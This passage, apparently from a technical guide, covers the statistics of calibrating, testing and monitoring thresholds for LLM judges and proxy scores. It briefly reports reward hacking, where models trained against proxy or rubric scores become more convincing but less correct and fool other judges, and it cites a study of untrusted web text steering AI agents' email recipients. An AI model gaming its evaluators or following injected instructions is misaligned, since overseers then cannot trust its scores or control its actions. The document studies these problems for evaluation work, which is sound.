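where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's ratings. The limit applies to random samples and to methods that use only the ratings and verdicts, not the content of each output. Tuned PPI reaches it when there are enough unrated outputs. In the worked example, ρ is 0.67, so 500 ratings can be worth at most 900, even with a million proxy verdicts.

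Their best-known result is that the multiplier is at most 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test. More precisely, the limit holds when the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs that people rate good. A judge can agree with people often and still provide no information, which helps explain the limit. For example, if people rate 90% of a chatbot's answers good, a judge that approves every answer agrees with them 90% of the time.

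The worked example falls outside this condition because the proxy agrees with people on 94% of replies, while only 90% of replies are good. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues show that if the proxy makes ε times as many mistakes as the chatbot, the multiplier can be at most 2/ε. Here ε is 6%/10% = 0.6, so the multiplier can be at most 3.3, but it is only 1.8. If the proxy disagreed with people on 4% of replies instead of 6%, the multiplier would rise to about 2.5.

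The limit applies to the proxy for rare harms, even though the proxy is 94.9% accurate, because 98% of the replies are harmless. To avoid the limit, the proxy would have to disagree with people on fewer than 2% of replies. Judges therefore save the fewest ratings when the chatbot is already very safe, which is also when the operator needs the most ratings to prove that it is safe.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible multiplier for several judges on MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped consistently. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the multiplier slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 points less accurate than the judge.

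The judges in those tests date from 2023 and 2024, and the limit depends on the gap between judge and chatbot, so newer judges can do much better on some tasks. When a judge and people choose each answer about equally often, kappa is close to ρ. The kappa of 0.88 that Norman and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.6 on objectively correct answers would give a multiplier of about 4.4. Their best kappa on human preferences, 0.51, would give about 1.35. An operator who uses a frontier judge to check a small, cheap chatbot's facts could therefore save many ratings, but would probably save few when measuring whether people like its replies.

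### Choosing which outputs to rate

An operator can save more ratings by choosing which outputs people rate, because ratings are most useful where the proxy leaves the most doubt. In the worked example, a flagged reply has a 70% chance of being bad and an unflagged one has a 3.3% chance, so the flagged replies are much more uncertain.

For the most precise estimate, the operator should make the number of ratings in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its ratings. This product is 0.1 × 0.46 for flagged replies and 0.9 × 0.18 for the rest, so about 110 of the 500 ratings should go to flagged replies, compared with 50 in a random sample. When the groups are weighted by their true shares, the 500 ratings give an estimate as precise as about 1,040 random ratings would, up from 890 with tuned PPI. Shen and colleagues use a similar rule in their grouped version,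 where people rate more outputs from the groups with the most uncertain labels.

Operators often want to adjust which outputs they rate as ratings arrive, for example by rating more replies on a topic where the first few were bad. A simple average of the ratings would then be biased because it would count that topic too heavily. As before, weighting each rating by one over its output's chance of being chosen corrects the bias.

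*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun et al., 2026) combines this weighting with PPI to rank models. Ranking platforms such as Arena often use earlier votes to choose which two models to compare next, and their rankings are still very uncertain. In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's maths leaderboard, the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29. The method adds a judge's predictions, weighted separately for each pair of models, and corrects them with the weighted human votes. In simulations, it reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

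Sargent and colleagues also prove that some random sampling has to continue unless the judge is perfect, though the platform needs less of it as the judge improves. A chatbot operator would therefore have to give even the lowest-scoring replies some chance of a human rating.

The chance of rating an unflagged reply should not be too small. If the operator rates one in a thousand unflagged replies, each bad one found counts as 1,000 bad replies, which adds 2 percentage points to the estimated rate of bad replies in a set of 50,000.

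Choosing ratings adaptively also rules out the exact binomial bound, which assumes a random sample. Sargent and colleagues' intervals rely on large samples and apply to rankings, not thresholds. Einbinder and colleagues point to a method by Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro that sets thresholds while choosing which cases to label, and whose guarantee holds at every step. The method requires the risk to move in only one direction as the threshold increases. The average loss over all prompts meets this requirement, but the error rate among accepted outputs may not.

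Finally, the operator has to decide how many outputs to run through the judge, which matters if each verdict costs money. With plain PPI, the best number of unrated outputs for each rated one is roughly

√( Var(r_m)/Var(r − r_m) × cost of a rating/cost of a verdict ).

If a human rating costs 100 times as much as a verdict, the worked example needs only about 12 unrated replies for each rated one. Judging 6,000 replies would make the 500 human ratings worth about 670, compared with 740 for 50,000 replies. Beyond about 6,000 replies, the money is better spent on more human ratings.

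## Testing whether the calibration holds on unseen prompts

A calibrated threshold limits, with the chosen confidence, the average risk over the population from which the operator drew the calibration prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts or particular topics or groups of users. For example, a chatbot that always fails on one prompt in 50 and never on the others meets a target of 5%, but everyone who sends one of those prompts gets a bad reply. The guarantee also no longer applies if the population changes.

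### Groups hidden by the average

If a group makes up a share g of the population and the overall risk is at most α, the group's own risk can be as high as α/g. With an overall limit of 2%, a group that sends 5% of prompts could have a risk as high as 0.02/0.05 = 40%. The worst case is that every bad reply goes to that group, for example because the proxy handles its language badly. When the limit applies to accepted replies, g is the group's share of those replies.

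*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AI agents that fill in fields such as the recipient, the amount and the text of an email. Words from an untrusted web page may influence the text but should never set the recipient. Fields that decide where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on the average across all fields would let an attacker control as many as about 8% of these fields. On one benchmark, a single threshold kept the average at 2.9%, well below the 10% limit, but let through every attacked field of this kind.

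Rahman and colleagues' remedy, role-stratified control, gives each type of field its own threshold and limit. An operator can do the same for languages or topics, but each group then needs its own ratings. The method uses the same rule as the panel method of Cheng and colleagues, so a group with n ratings and no failures can support a limit no lower than 1/(n + 1). A 2% limit therefore needs at least 49 ratings per group, and even then it holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

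For 95% confidence, each group needs 149 ratings without a failure, or 2,980 across 20 groups. If the operator wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, a Bonferroni correction raises this to 297 per group and 5,940 in total.

Rare groups may never reach these numbers. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 calibration fields for destinations, enough to support a 1% limit. They had at most 22 for passwords and other credentials, and the lowest limit these could support averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. Their method pools rare types, but the limit then applies only to the pool's average, so one type within it can still exceed the limit.

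### What can change after calibration

Four kinds of change can make a threshold invalid, and the proxy scores don't always reveal them.

| Change | What breaks | Effect on the proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| New topics or languages | The mix of prompts, and often the proxy's accuracy | Often visible |
| New or updated chatbot | The human rating that goes with a given score | Sometimes visible |
| New raters or standards | The meaning of "bad" | None |
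| Replies selected or trained for good scores | The proxy's accuracy among the best-scoring replies | Scores improve |

Confidence scores that are useful on familiar topics can become useless on new ones. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as when routing a customer's message to the right department. The small model Qwen3-0.6B was right 73% of the time on ordinary test data but only 18% of the time on bank customers' queries with 77 possible answers, and its confidence did not fall to match. On those queries and on financial tweets, 30% to 60% of the decisions in its most confident 5% were wrong. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, their system still answered about 60% of the cases.

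The calibration can fail on a new chatbot even if the prompts stay the same, because the proxy may score its replies highly for different reasons. In Fiedler's biology test, for example, the judges marked one model's answers much less reliably than the other's. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports that, on coding problems, GPT-4o-mini's scores overrated GPT-4o-mini's own solutions by 6.5 percentage points after calibration on a different system's solutions.

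New raters can change the risk even though the prompts, replies and scores stay the same. If people rated 40 of 1,000 accepted replies as toxic, and a new rulebook that counts mild insults adds another 30, the risk rises from 4% to 7%. This is fairly easy to fix because the operator still has the old replies and their scores. The new raters can rate those replies under the new rules, and the operator can then repeat the search for a threshold.

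### Selecting or training for good scores

An operator can invalidate a threshold by using the proxy more heavily. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are bad but receive the best possible score, and all the others are good and have ordinary scores. If the chatbot sends one random reply per prompt, 1% of replies are bad. If it generates 32 replies and sends the one with the best score, it sends a bad one whenever the 32 include at least one of these:

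1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27.5%.

No threshold can help, because any threshold that accepts the good replies also accepts the bad ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the general point that, under this kind of pressure, the proxy's accuracy among high-quality replies matters, not its overall accuracy.

Training a chatbot to score well has a similar effect. With more optimization, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces this finding to a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who observed it both in training and when picking the best of several replies.

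Recent experiments show the same pattern with newer kinds of proxy. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained against a rubric score improved on a separate "gold" score for medical questions until about step 240. The gold score peaked there at 31.2% and then fell, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal model before and after training against a proxy reward. Of 320 held-out examples, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal phrasing, so they would probably have looked better to a hurried reader. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that judge models are also easy to exploit when they reward answers to school maths problems.

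*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem without removing it. It also cites evidence that wrong answers trained to convince one judge can convince judges from other model families. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but helps less each time.

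As with retries, an operator who only selects among replies can deal with this by calibrating on the replies the chatbot would send. After training against a proxy, the old threshold is no longer valid, and people have to rate the trained chatbot's replies. Using a different proxy for the gate than for the training is also sensible, though the evidence on convincing wrong answers suggests this may not be enough.

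### Designing the test

Many operators test a threshold on a random part of the rated data. This is a good way to catch mistakes such as duplicated prompts or a wrong formula. But a random split puts every topic and month in both the data used to set the threshold and the data used to test it, so the test can't show how well the threshold works on a new topic or in a new month.

The order of the data can make a large difference to whether thresholds hold. Kotte calibrated thresholds on the first 60% of several datasets and tested them on the rest. One dataset was in order of publication, and others were in order of source or subject. The fixed thresholds missed their targets in 15 of 25 cases.

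A more demanding test has five steps:

1. Before calibrating, set aside several whole topics or languages, at least one whole source of prompts, the most recent period, and a random sample of everything else.
2. Choose the threshold using only the remaining data.
3. Run the complete system on each test set, including any retries, and record its acceptance rate.
4. Have people rate a random sample of the accepted replies from each set, under the same instructions as before and without seeing the scores.
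5. Compare each set's risk with the target, and its acceptance rate with the rate in calibration.

Suppose the target risk is 5% and people rate 300 accepted replies from one set. If 8 or fewer are bad, the operator can be 95% confident that the risk in that set is within the target, and if 22 or more are bad, that it isn't. A count between 9 and 21 is inconclusive, and this will happen often. A threshold with a true risk of 3% would pass this test only about 45% of the time. With 1,000 rated replies, the limit for passing is 38 bad ones, and the same threshold would pass about 94% of the time.

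The acceptance rate needs no human ratings, so the operator can compute it for every test set. If the chatbot answered 60% of prompts in calibration but answers only 35% on a new topic, something has changed, and the chatbot may be of little use on that topic even if its risk is low. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence that the calibration still holds, because a proxy can give equally high confidence scores on prompts where it is wrong.

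To draw conclusions about untested topics, the operator has to count topics instead of replies. Suppose the threshold meets its target on all ten held-out topics. Even if these are a random sample of the topics that will come up, as many as 26% of future topics could miss the target (at 95% confidence). Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 held-out topics with no failures.

An operator who changes the threshold after seeing the test results has used the test set for calibration, so the new threshold needs to be tested on a new set of unseen prompts.

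### Moving a threshold to a new dataset

Kotte also applied thresholds from one dataset, unchanged, to another. He​re the thresholds for finding names in news text were used on social media posts and Wikipedia, and those for TriviaQA were used on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. Testing four to six models on each pair of datasets gave 16 transfers. The target error rate among accepted outputs was 10%.

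The thresholds missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and in the other two the models accepted almost no outputs. In the 14 failures, the error rate among accepted outputs ranged from 19% to 100%. In four of them, that rate was higher than the error rate across all outputs, so accepting outputs at random would have worked better.

The new datasets were hard, with base risks between 40% and 84%. By the earlier formula, any method would have had to abstain on at least 33% of inputs for the lowest-risk dataset and 82% for the highest-risk one. The change of dataset may not explain all the failures. Kotte could certify almost no thresholds for these tasks at a 10% target even when the test data came from the same source as the calibration data, so some of the thresholds may have been too lenient to begin with.

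A milder experiment shows the effect of the change itself more clearly. When Kotte made difficult cases up to three times as common in the test data, the share of thresholds that missed their targets rose from 8% to 56%.

Before moving a threshold to a new setting, an operator should estimate the base risk there, which takes few ratings. If 40 of 100 random outputs are bad, the 95% interval for the base risk is roughly 30% to 50%, and meeting a 10% target would probably require rejecting a large share of outputs.

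### Calibrating on more than one population

Saeed and colleagues tried to prepare for changes in the data by calibrating on both ordinary and shifted data. The ordinary data came from the four tasks they had trained the model on, and the shifted data came from two other tasks, science questions and recognising emotions in text. They then tested the thresholds on nine further changes, such as new subjects, different proportions of right answers and reworded options. They did this for three training runs, giving 27 tests for each model. They searched for thresholds in the usual way, starting from the strictest, and used the exact binomial bound at 90% confidence.

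The table shows how often the error rate among answered cases exceeded a 10% target, using the researchers' own risk score.

| Data used to set the threshold | Qwen3-0.6B: misses of 27 | Qwen3-0.6B: answered | Qwen3-4B: misses of 27 | Qwen3-4B: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and shifted, pooled | 8 | 39.1% | 3 | 55.9% |
| Ordinary only | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.4% |
| Each separately, keeping the stricter threshold | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

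The stricter threshold gave the fewest misses for both models. The difference between 3 and 4 misses is negligible, but the pattern was clearer across all three targets (5%, 10% and 20%) combined, where the stricter threshold missed 7 times for the smaller model and 4 times for the larger one. Using ordinary data only gave 18 and 9 misses, and using pooled data gave 22 and 12.

A threshold that is safe on both ordinary and shifted cases is safe on any mixture of them, because the mixture's risk is a weighted average of the two risks. Pooling the cases for calibration makes the threshold safe only for the mixture in the calibration set. A pooled threshold could have a risk of 2% on ordinary cases and 15% on shifted ones, and its overall risk would then rise as shifted cases became more common. An operator who searches for a threshold on each kind of case separately should use the same list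 of thresholds in both searches and halve δ for each, since either search could fail by chance.

None of this guarantees anything about a change that differs from both calibration sets. Saeed and colleagues noticed the advantage of the stricter threshold only after seeing the results, and they say it still needs confirmation. The 27 tests also reuse the same items across training runs, so they amount to fewer than 27 independent tests.

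The choice of score also mattered. With pooled data, a threshold on the smaller model's highest probability missed a 10% target 15 times, while a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two probabilities missed it 5 times. A probability of 0.6 presumably means something different with 2 options than with 77.

### Adjusting for a known change in prompts

If only the mix of prompts has changed, the operator can sometimes reuse the old ratings by giving each one a weight:

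w = frequency of this kind of prompt now / frequency in the calibration set.

Suppose 80% of the accepted replies in the calibration set were in English and 20% were in Spanish, and 2% of the English replies and 8% of the Spanish ones were bad. The average risk was 3.2%. If the new traffic is half English and half Spanish, each English rating gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each Spanish rating gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the weighted risk is 5%.

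Reweighting makes the ratings less informative. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

so 500 ratings with these weights are worth about 320. The exact binomial bound no longer applies to the weighted total, but the operator can compute one for each language and combine them, splitting δ between the two.

Reweighting assumes that the share of bad replies in each language has not changed, and that the calibration set includes every kind of prompt that now arrives. If the new traffic includes Portuguese and the calibration set has none, reweighting cannot correct for the gap. It could not have fixed Kotte's transfers either, because the minimum abstention rate depends on the base risk in the new population.

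Reweighting one chatbot's replies to represent another's is much harder. Landesberg and Narayan weighted each stored reply by how much more likely the new system was to write it. After they smoothed the weights, the effective sample size was more than 80% of the actual one, which seemed adequate. But the method ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The old system had rarely written replies typical of the new ones, and the probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. Generating and scoring fresh replies from the new system worked far better and is inexpensive.

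When the change is small but of unknown kind, there is a simple worst-case bound. The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If it is TV, and losses lie between 0 and 1, then

new risk ≤ α + TV.

The bound holds because at most a share TV of the new cases lacks a counterpart in the old population, and at worst all of those cases have a loss of 1. In the example with two languages, TV is 30%, so the bound is 33.2%, although the true risk is only 5%. The bound is useful only for very small changes. For instance, an operator who expects TV to stay below 2% could calibrate for a risk of 3% to keep the risk within 5%.

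That version applies when the loss is averaged over all prompts, or when the change is measured among accepted replies only. If TV is measured over all prompts but the limit applies to accepted replies, the effect is larger. With an acceptance rate of 60% before and after the change, a target of 5% and a TV of 2%, the risk among accepted replies could reach (0.6 × 5% + 2%)/0.6 ≈ 8.3%. TV also has to include changes in the replies and in how people rate them, which the operator can't measure from the prompts. In practice, nobody can compute TV for free text, and comparing the shares of a few topics gives only a lower limit on it.

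### When bad outputs become more common

Sometimes the prompts look much the same but the chatbot fails more often. The Rogan–Gladen correction can account for this, while the other corrections generally can't. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* attributes the difference to what each method assumes stays constant.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In the calibration set, 5% of replies are bad, but the true share has since risen to 20%, so the judge now flags 22% of replies.

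| Method | What it assumes to be constant | Estimate (truth: 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | 20.0% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | The average gap between human ratings and verdicts | 17.8% |
| Share of bad replies among flagged and unflagged ones | What a flag means | 11.1% |

The last method is the least accurate because 82% of flagged replies are now bad, up from 49% in the calibration set.

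Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 9,999 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which one answer won about half the time. When they built calibration sets in which that answer won 30% or 70% of the time, their own method was off by 14 percentage points in one direction or the other, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. When the calibration set matched the test data, however, their method had a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

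The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed, and it is unreliable if they change. When a chatbot fails more often, the cause is often harder prompts, which can also make failures more difficult for the judge to spot. If the judge in the example caught only 70% of bad replies on the new prompts, it would flag 18% of all replies, and the corrected estimate of the share of bad replies would be 15.3% instead of the true 20%. An operator can check whether the error rates have changed only by having people rate some of the new outputs.

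### Auditing each new model

Testing the calibration is central to Landesberg and Narayan's method. They learn how a cheap judge's scores relate to expensive labels on one system, then test whether that relationship still holds for each other system they apply it to.

The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and replies from five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, a copy with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a version told to give confusing, unhelpful answers, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4.1-nano scored every reply. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment shows how well a cheap model's scores can be made to match a stronger model's, and human ratings may be harder to match.

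The method fits a curve that turns each judge score into an expected label, with the reply's length as an optional input. With labels for 5% of the starting system's replies, or about 250, it ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at about one fourteenth of the total cost of labelling everything with GPT-5. Across all the settings tested, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw judge scores.

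Calibration improved the ranking only slightly but greatly improved the estimates. The 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

For each new system, the researchers recommend collecting 50 to 200 expensive labels and computing the average of

label − predicted label.

If this average differs significantly from zero, the operator has to recalibrate or stop quoting absolute scores for that system. In the experiment, three of the four new systems passed. The unhelpful one failed. Its average was −0.31, where scores run from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge was rating its replies far too highly. The researchers ran this check with labels for 25% of the replies instead of 5%.

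The unhelpful system was easy to catch. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, so 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02. The audit would almost always detect an error of 0.31, but it would detect an error of 0.03 only about a third of the time. A pass with few labels may mean only that the audit was too small. It is safer to decide in advance how large an error is tolerable and to require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit.

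An audit of the average can also miss the errors that matter most for a threshold. If the judge overrates 100 replies near the threshold by 0.2 and underrates 200 excellent replies by 0.1, the errors cancel and the average error is zero. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that their test does not cover subgroups or the extremes of the scores, and they suggest checking ten bands of scores separately. An operator who cares only about a gate can check it more directly by having people rate a random sample of the replies it accepts from the new system.

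## Monitoring the threshold after deployment

A threshold that passed every test before launch can stop working later. The operator can track the proxy score of every reply at almost no cost, but only human ratings can show whether a given score still corresponds to the same level of harm.

### What an operator can watch without people

The chatbot's logs contain the distribution of proxy scores, the acceptance rate and the average number of replies generated before one passes. These figures cover every prompt, so even small changes are visible. With 10,000 prompts a day and a usual acceptance rate of 60%, chance moves the daily rate by only about 0.5 percentage points, so a fall to 57% clearly shows that something has changed.

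None of these figures shows how people would rate the accepted replies. The risk among those replies is

risk = sum over scores s of P(score is s) × P(bad, given score s),

and the logs contain only the first factor. Suppose the chatbot picks up a new slur that the toxicity classifier doesn't recognise, so replies containing it score as low as harmless ones. The share of bad replies among those accepted could rise from 3% to 8% without any change in the logs.

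Saeed and colleagues tested several alarms on streams of 200 ordinary decisions followed by 200 from a changed source. When all the later inputs came from new subjects, alarms based on unfamiliar inputs or high predicted risk went off in 97% to 99% of streams, after 6 to 13 decisions on average. When only the proportions of right answers changed, these alarms almost never went off. An alarm that compared how often the model chose each answer with the usual frequencies detected 95% to 99% of those changes, but it also went off in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams.

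After an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold. On MMLU questions, which the models often got wrong with high confidence, this reduced the share of streams that exceeded a 10% error target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. A stricter threshold is therefore a reasonable stopgap while people rate new replies, but it may not keep errors within the target.

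### Checking whether the proxy has changed

If another company runs the proxy, that company may update the model without notice. The operator can check for this by regularly rescoring a fixed set of stored replies. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so any difference suggests a new version. A judge model's scores can vary from run to run, so the operator needs a statistical test to distinguish an update from ordinary variation.

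In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) mixes stored items with human ratings, called anchors, into the stream of new outputs. The anchor test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings on these items. Since the anchors and their ratings never change, only a change in the judge can shift this gap. A second test tracks the judge's scores on new outputs. The method attributes a change to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the second test or soon after it, and to the chatbot if only the second test raises an alarm.

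When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the chatbot. After a switch to stricter judging instructions, its result was correct in 110 of 120 runs. Li also found that a single test across all topics could miss a drop in quality limited to one topic, while separate tests for each topic detected it.

Anchors can't show that a judge misreads a new kind of reply, because the stored set contains no such replies. In the new slur example, the anchor scores would stay the same. Li's second test uses a strong judge's verdicts as the truth about the chatbot. People therefore still have to rate new outputs.

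Netflix uses judge models to check hundreds of thousands of short explanations of its recommendations each week. The system revises a rejected explanation up to three times and drops it if it still fails (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). Kong, Tan and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the first-attempt pass rate as a sign that the generator has got worse. But the rate would also fall if the judge had become stricter, so it is safer to check the anchors first.

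### A weekly human audit

Netflix also has people rate about 300 fresh explanations a week, and it retunes the judge when its agreement with people falls too far. A chatbot operator can run a similar audit by having people rate a random sample of the replies users received, including any sent after retries. The raters should work under the same conditions as in calibration. The operator can also mix in some old calibration replies. If people now rate these differently, the raters' standards have changed.

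Suppose people rate 200 accepted replies a week and the limit is 5% bad replies. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the sample would contain ten bad replies on average, and 16 or more in only about 4% of weeks. The operator can therefore treat 16 or more as a sign that the rate is above the limit.

| True rate of bad replies | Chance of an alarm in one week |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 7% | 33% |
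| 10% | 86% |

The weekly audit of 200 replies usually catches a doubling of the risk within a week, but in two weeks out of three it misses a rise to 7%. A week without an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even with ten bad replies out of 200, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 8.4%. Combining four weeks gives 800 ratings, and an alarm at 51 or more bad replies would catch a rate of 7% about 77% of the time. At the 25 items an hour that Ding and colleagues reported, each weekly audit takes one person eight hours.

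Rating perhaps 50 rejected replies a week is also worthwhile. The ratings show how many good replies the gate blocks, and the operator will need them to judge whether a looser threshold would be safe.

As in calibration, a set of deliberately difficult cases can't replace the random sample. Kong and colleagues report that people failed 54% of the roughly 900 explanations in Netflix's initial benchmark, although failures were much rarer in normal output.

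### Tests that the operator can check at any time

An operator who runs the audit every week will eventually get a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year is about 90% if the true rate of bad replies is exactly 5%, but only about 2% if it is 3%. Raising the alarm level from 16 to 22 bad replies would keep the yearly chance below 5% even when the true rate is at the 5% limit, but the audit would then catch a true rate of 10% in only about 35% of weeks.

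Checking more often causes more false alarms. When Li followed the common practice of repeating a standard test on a moving window after every new observation, the test raised an alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. One such test is the betting method from calibration with the bet reversed, so that the wealth grows when the risk is above the limit. Each rating r multiplies the wealth by

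1 + κ(r − α).

With α = 5% and κ = 0.42, each bad reply multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and each good one by 0.979. Raising the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even over many years. If the true rate of bad replies is 10% from the start, the alarm takes about 220 ratings on average, or just over a week. At 7%, the alarm takes about 840, or just over four weeks.

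This simple version is slow to detect a rise in the rate after a long safe period, because that period uses up the wealth. After ten weeks at a true rate of 2%, the test would need almost eleven more weeks to detect a jump to 10%. The operator can avoid long delays by starting a new test every quarter. Requiring a wealth of 80 instead of 20 then keeps the chance of a false alarm across the year's four tests to at most 5%.

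*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies tests of this kind to each candidate threshold separately, so an operator could use them to find a stricter threshold that has not yet failed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines machine verdicts with a small number of true labels, as in prediction-powered inference. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current risk exceeds the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance.

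### Moving the threshold after each rating

Instead of waiting for an alarm, the operator can adjust the threshold continuously. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does this after every rated outcome. For a toxicity score, where a lower threshold is stricter, the update is

new λ = old λ + γ × (α − loss),

where γ sets the size of the steps and the loss is 0 if the chatbot declines to answer. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a bad reply lowers the threshold by 0.0095, and a good reply or a refusal raises it by 0.0005. One bad reply therefore cancels out 19 rounds without one.

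Adding up all the updates over T prompts gives

average loss = α − (final λ − initial λ) / (γT).

If the threshold stays between 0 and 1, the average loss after 10,000 prompts is within 1 percentage point of α. This follows from simple algebra, so it holds even if the prompts change completely or the proxy scores are random.

The average loss counts every refusal as zero. Kotte points out that the risk among the outputs the system sends therefore tends towards the target α divided by the acceptance rate. With a target of 5% and an acceptance rate of 40%, 12.5% of the replies that users see would be bad. An average over time can also hide a bad period, since ten months at 2% and two months at 20% average 5%.

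In Kotte's test on datasets in their original order, updating reduced the number of missed targets from 15 of 25 to 1. On the 16 transfers to new datasets, however, it missed 14 targets, as many as the fixed thresholds did. An error in the method may partly explain this. Kotte prints the update above but applies it to confidence scores, where a higher threshold is stricter, so each mistake would make the system more lenient. In half of the transfers, the system accepted at least 90% of outputs even though 43% to 73% of those it accepted were wrong, which suggests that the code had the same error. A correct update would still have to reject many outputs, because the new datasets were hard.

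### Learning only from the replies that users see

Operators often have ratings only for the replies that the chatbot sent. Kotte proves that if conditions can change arbitrarily, no method that learns only from these ratings and sometimes sends a reply can guarantee that the average loss among sent replies always stays within the target. In the proof, an adversary makes the first sent reply as bad as possible, which brings the average loss to 1, above any useful target.

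Kotte concludes that the operator also needs ratings for withheld replies. But the adversary in Kotte's proof would defeat even a method that had those ratings, because the chatbot must decide whether to send a reply before anyone rates it. The proof therefore shows a limit on all monitoring, not just on learning from sent replies.

Ratings of withheld outputs can still help when changes are less extreme, because raters can check whether a kind of reply has become safe without showing it to users. Kotte tested a monitor that had ratings for every output. It certified no thresholds on the 16 transfers and so missed no targets, while on easier data it sent 65% to 97% of outputs. Its proof covers the average risk of past outputs that met the threshold, so after a sudden change, bad replies could still get through before that average rises noticeably.

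### Online control of the worst outcomes

Adaptive conformal inference works because an average builds up one loss at a time. CVaR is harder to control this way, because which losses count as the worst depends on all the others. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, solve this with the formula that expresses CVaR as a minimum over a cut-off, which they call c. In round t, with loss R, they compute

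s = c + max(R − c, 0) / (1 − β),

and then make two updates:

1. They change the threshold λ by γ × (α − s), so it becomes stricter when s is above the target.
2. They set c to the value that would have made the total of s over all past rounds as small as possible, with a penalty that keeps c near the middle of its range in the early rounds.

Suppose β = 0.85, α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and c = 0.05. A harmless round gives s = 0.05 and raises λ by 0.0025. A round with a loss of 0.35 gives s = 2.05 and lowers λ by 0.0975, which cancels 39 harmless rounds. The value of c also moves towards the 85% value-at-risk of the losses. A poor value of c usually makes s overstate the tail risk, so the threshold becomes stricter than necessary.

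Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds the CVaR of the losses is at most

α + C/√T,

where C is a constant, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. For an average loss, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T. The constant is also large. With β = 0.85, the main error term in their proof is about 14/√T. At 200 rated rounds a week, the bound after a year would exceed the target by about 0.15, which is more than the target of 0.1 itself. This is a worst case, and the method did much better in the experiments.

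Researchers tested the method on replies from Llama 3.2-3B, with a target of 0.1 for the 85% CVaR. In one test, the mix of replies stayed the same. In another, the replies became more toxic over time, and in the third, they became more toxic with sudden jumps. Excluding the first 100 rounds, the CVaR stayed close to the target in all three tests.

For comparison, they set a fixed threshold on the first 1,000 samples using their earlier method. It was far too strict, keeping the CVaR well below the target of 0.1 in all three tests. Drift can't explain this, because the mix did not change in the first test, and rising toxicity in the other two should have made an early threshold too lenient. The margin for sampling error may explain part of it. If the floored losses had a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin would be about 0.035, a third of the target. The experiment therefore shows that updating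 the threshold can avoid excessive caution, but not that it prevents breaches a fixed threshold would allow.

The "human" scores again came from Detoxify. With real people, every update would need ratings of all the candidates that pass, which is the work that using a proxy was supposed to avoid. An operator could update only on a random sample of prompts, but the guarantee would then cover only those prompts.

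The method is better suited to problems where losses can be observed without extra work. Chen and colleagues also used it to divide money between shares and government bonds, where market prices give the loss each day. From 1991 to 2025, the tail risk of a fixed division rose sharply in 2008 and after the pandemic, while that of the updated division stayed near its target.

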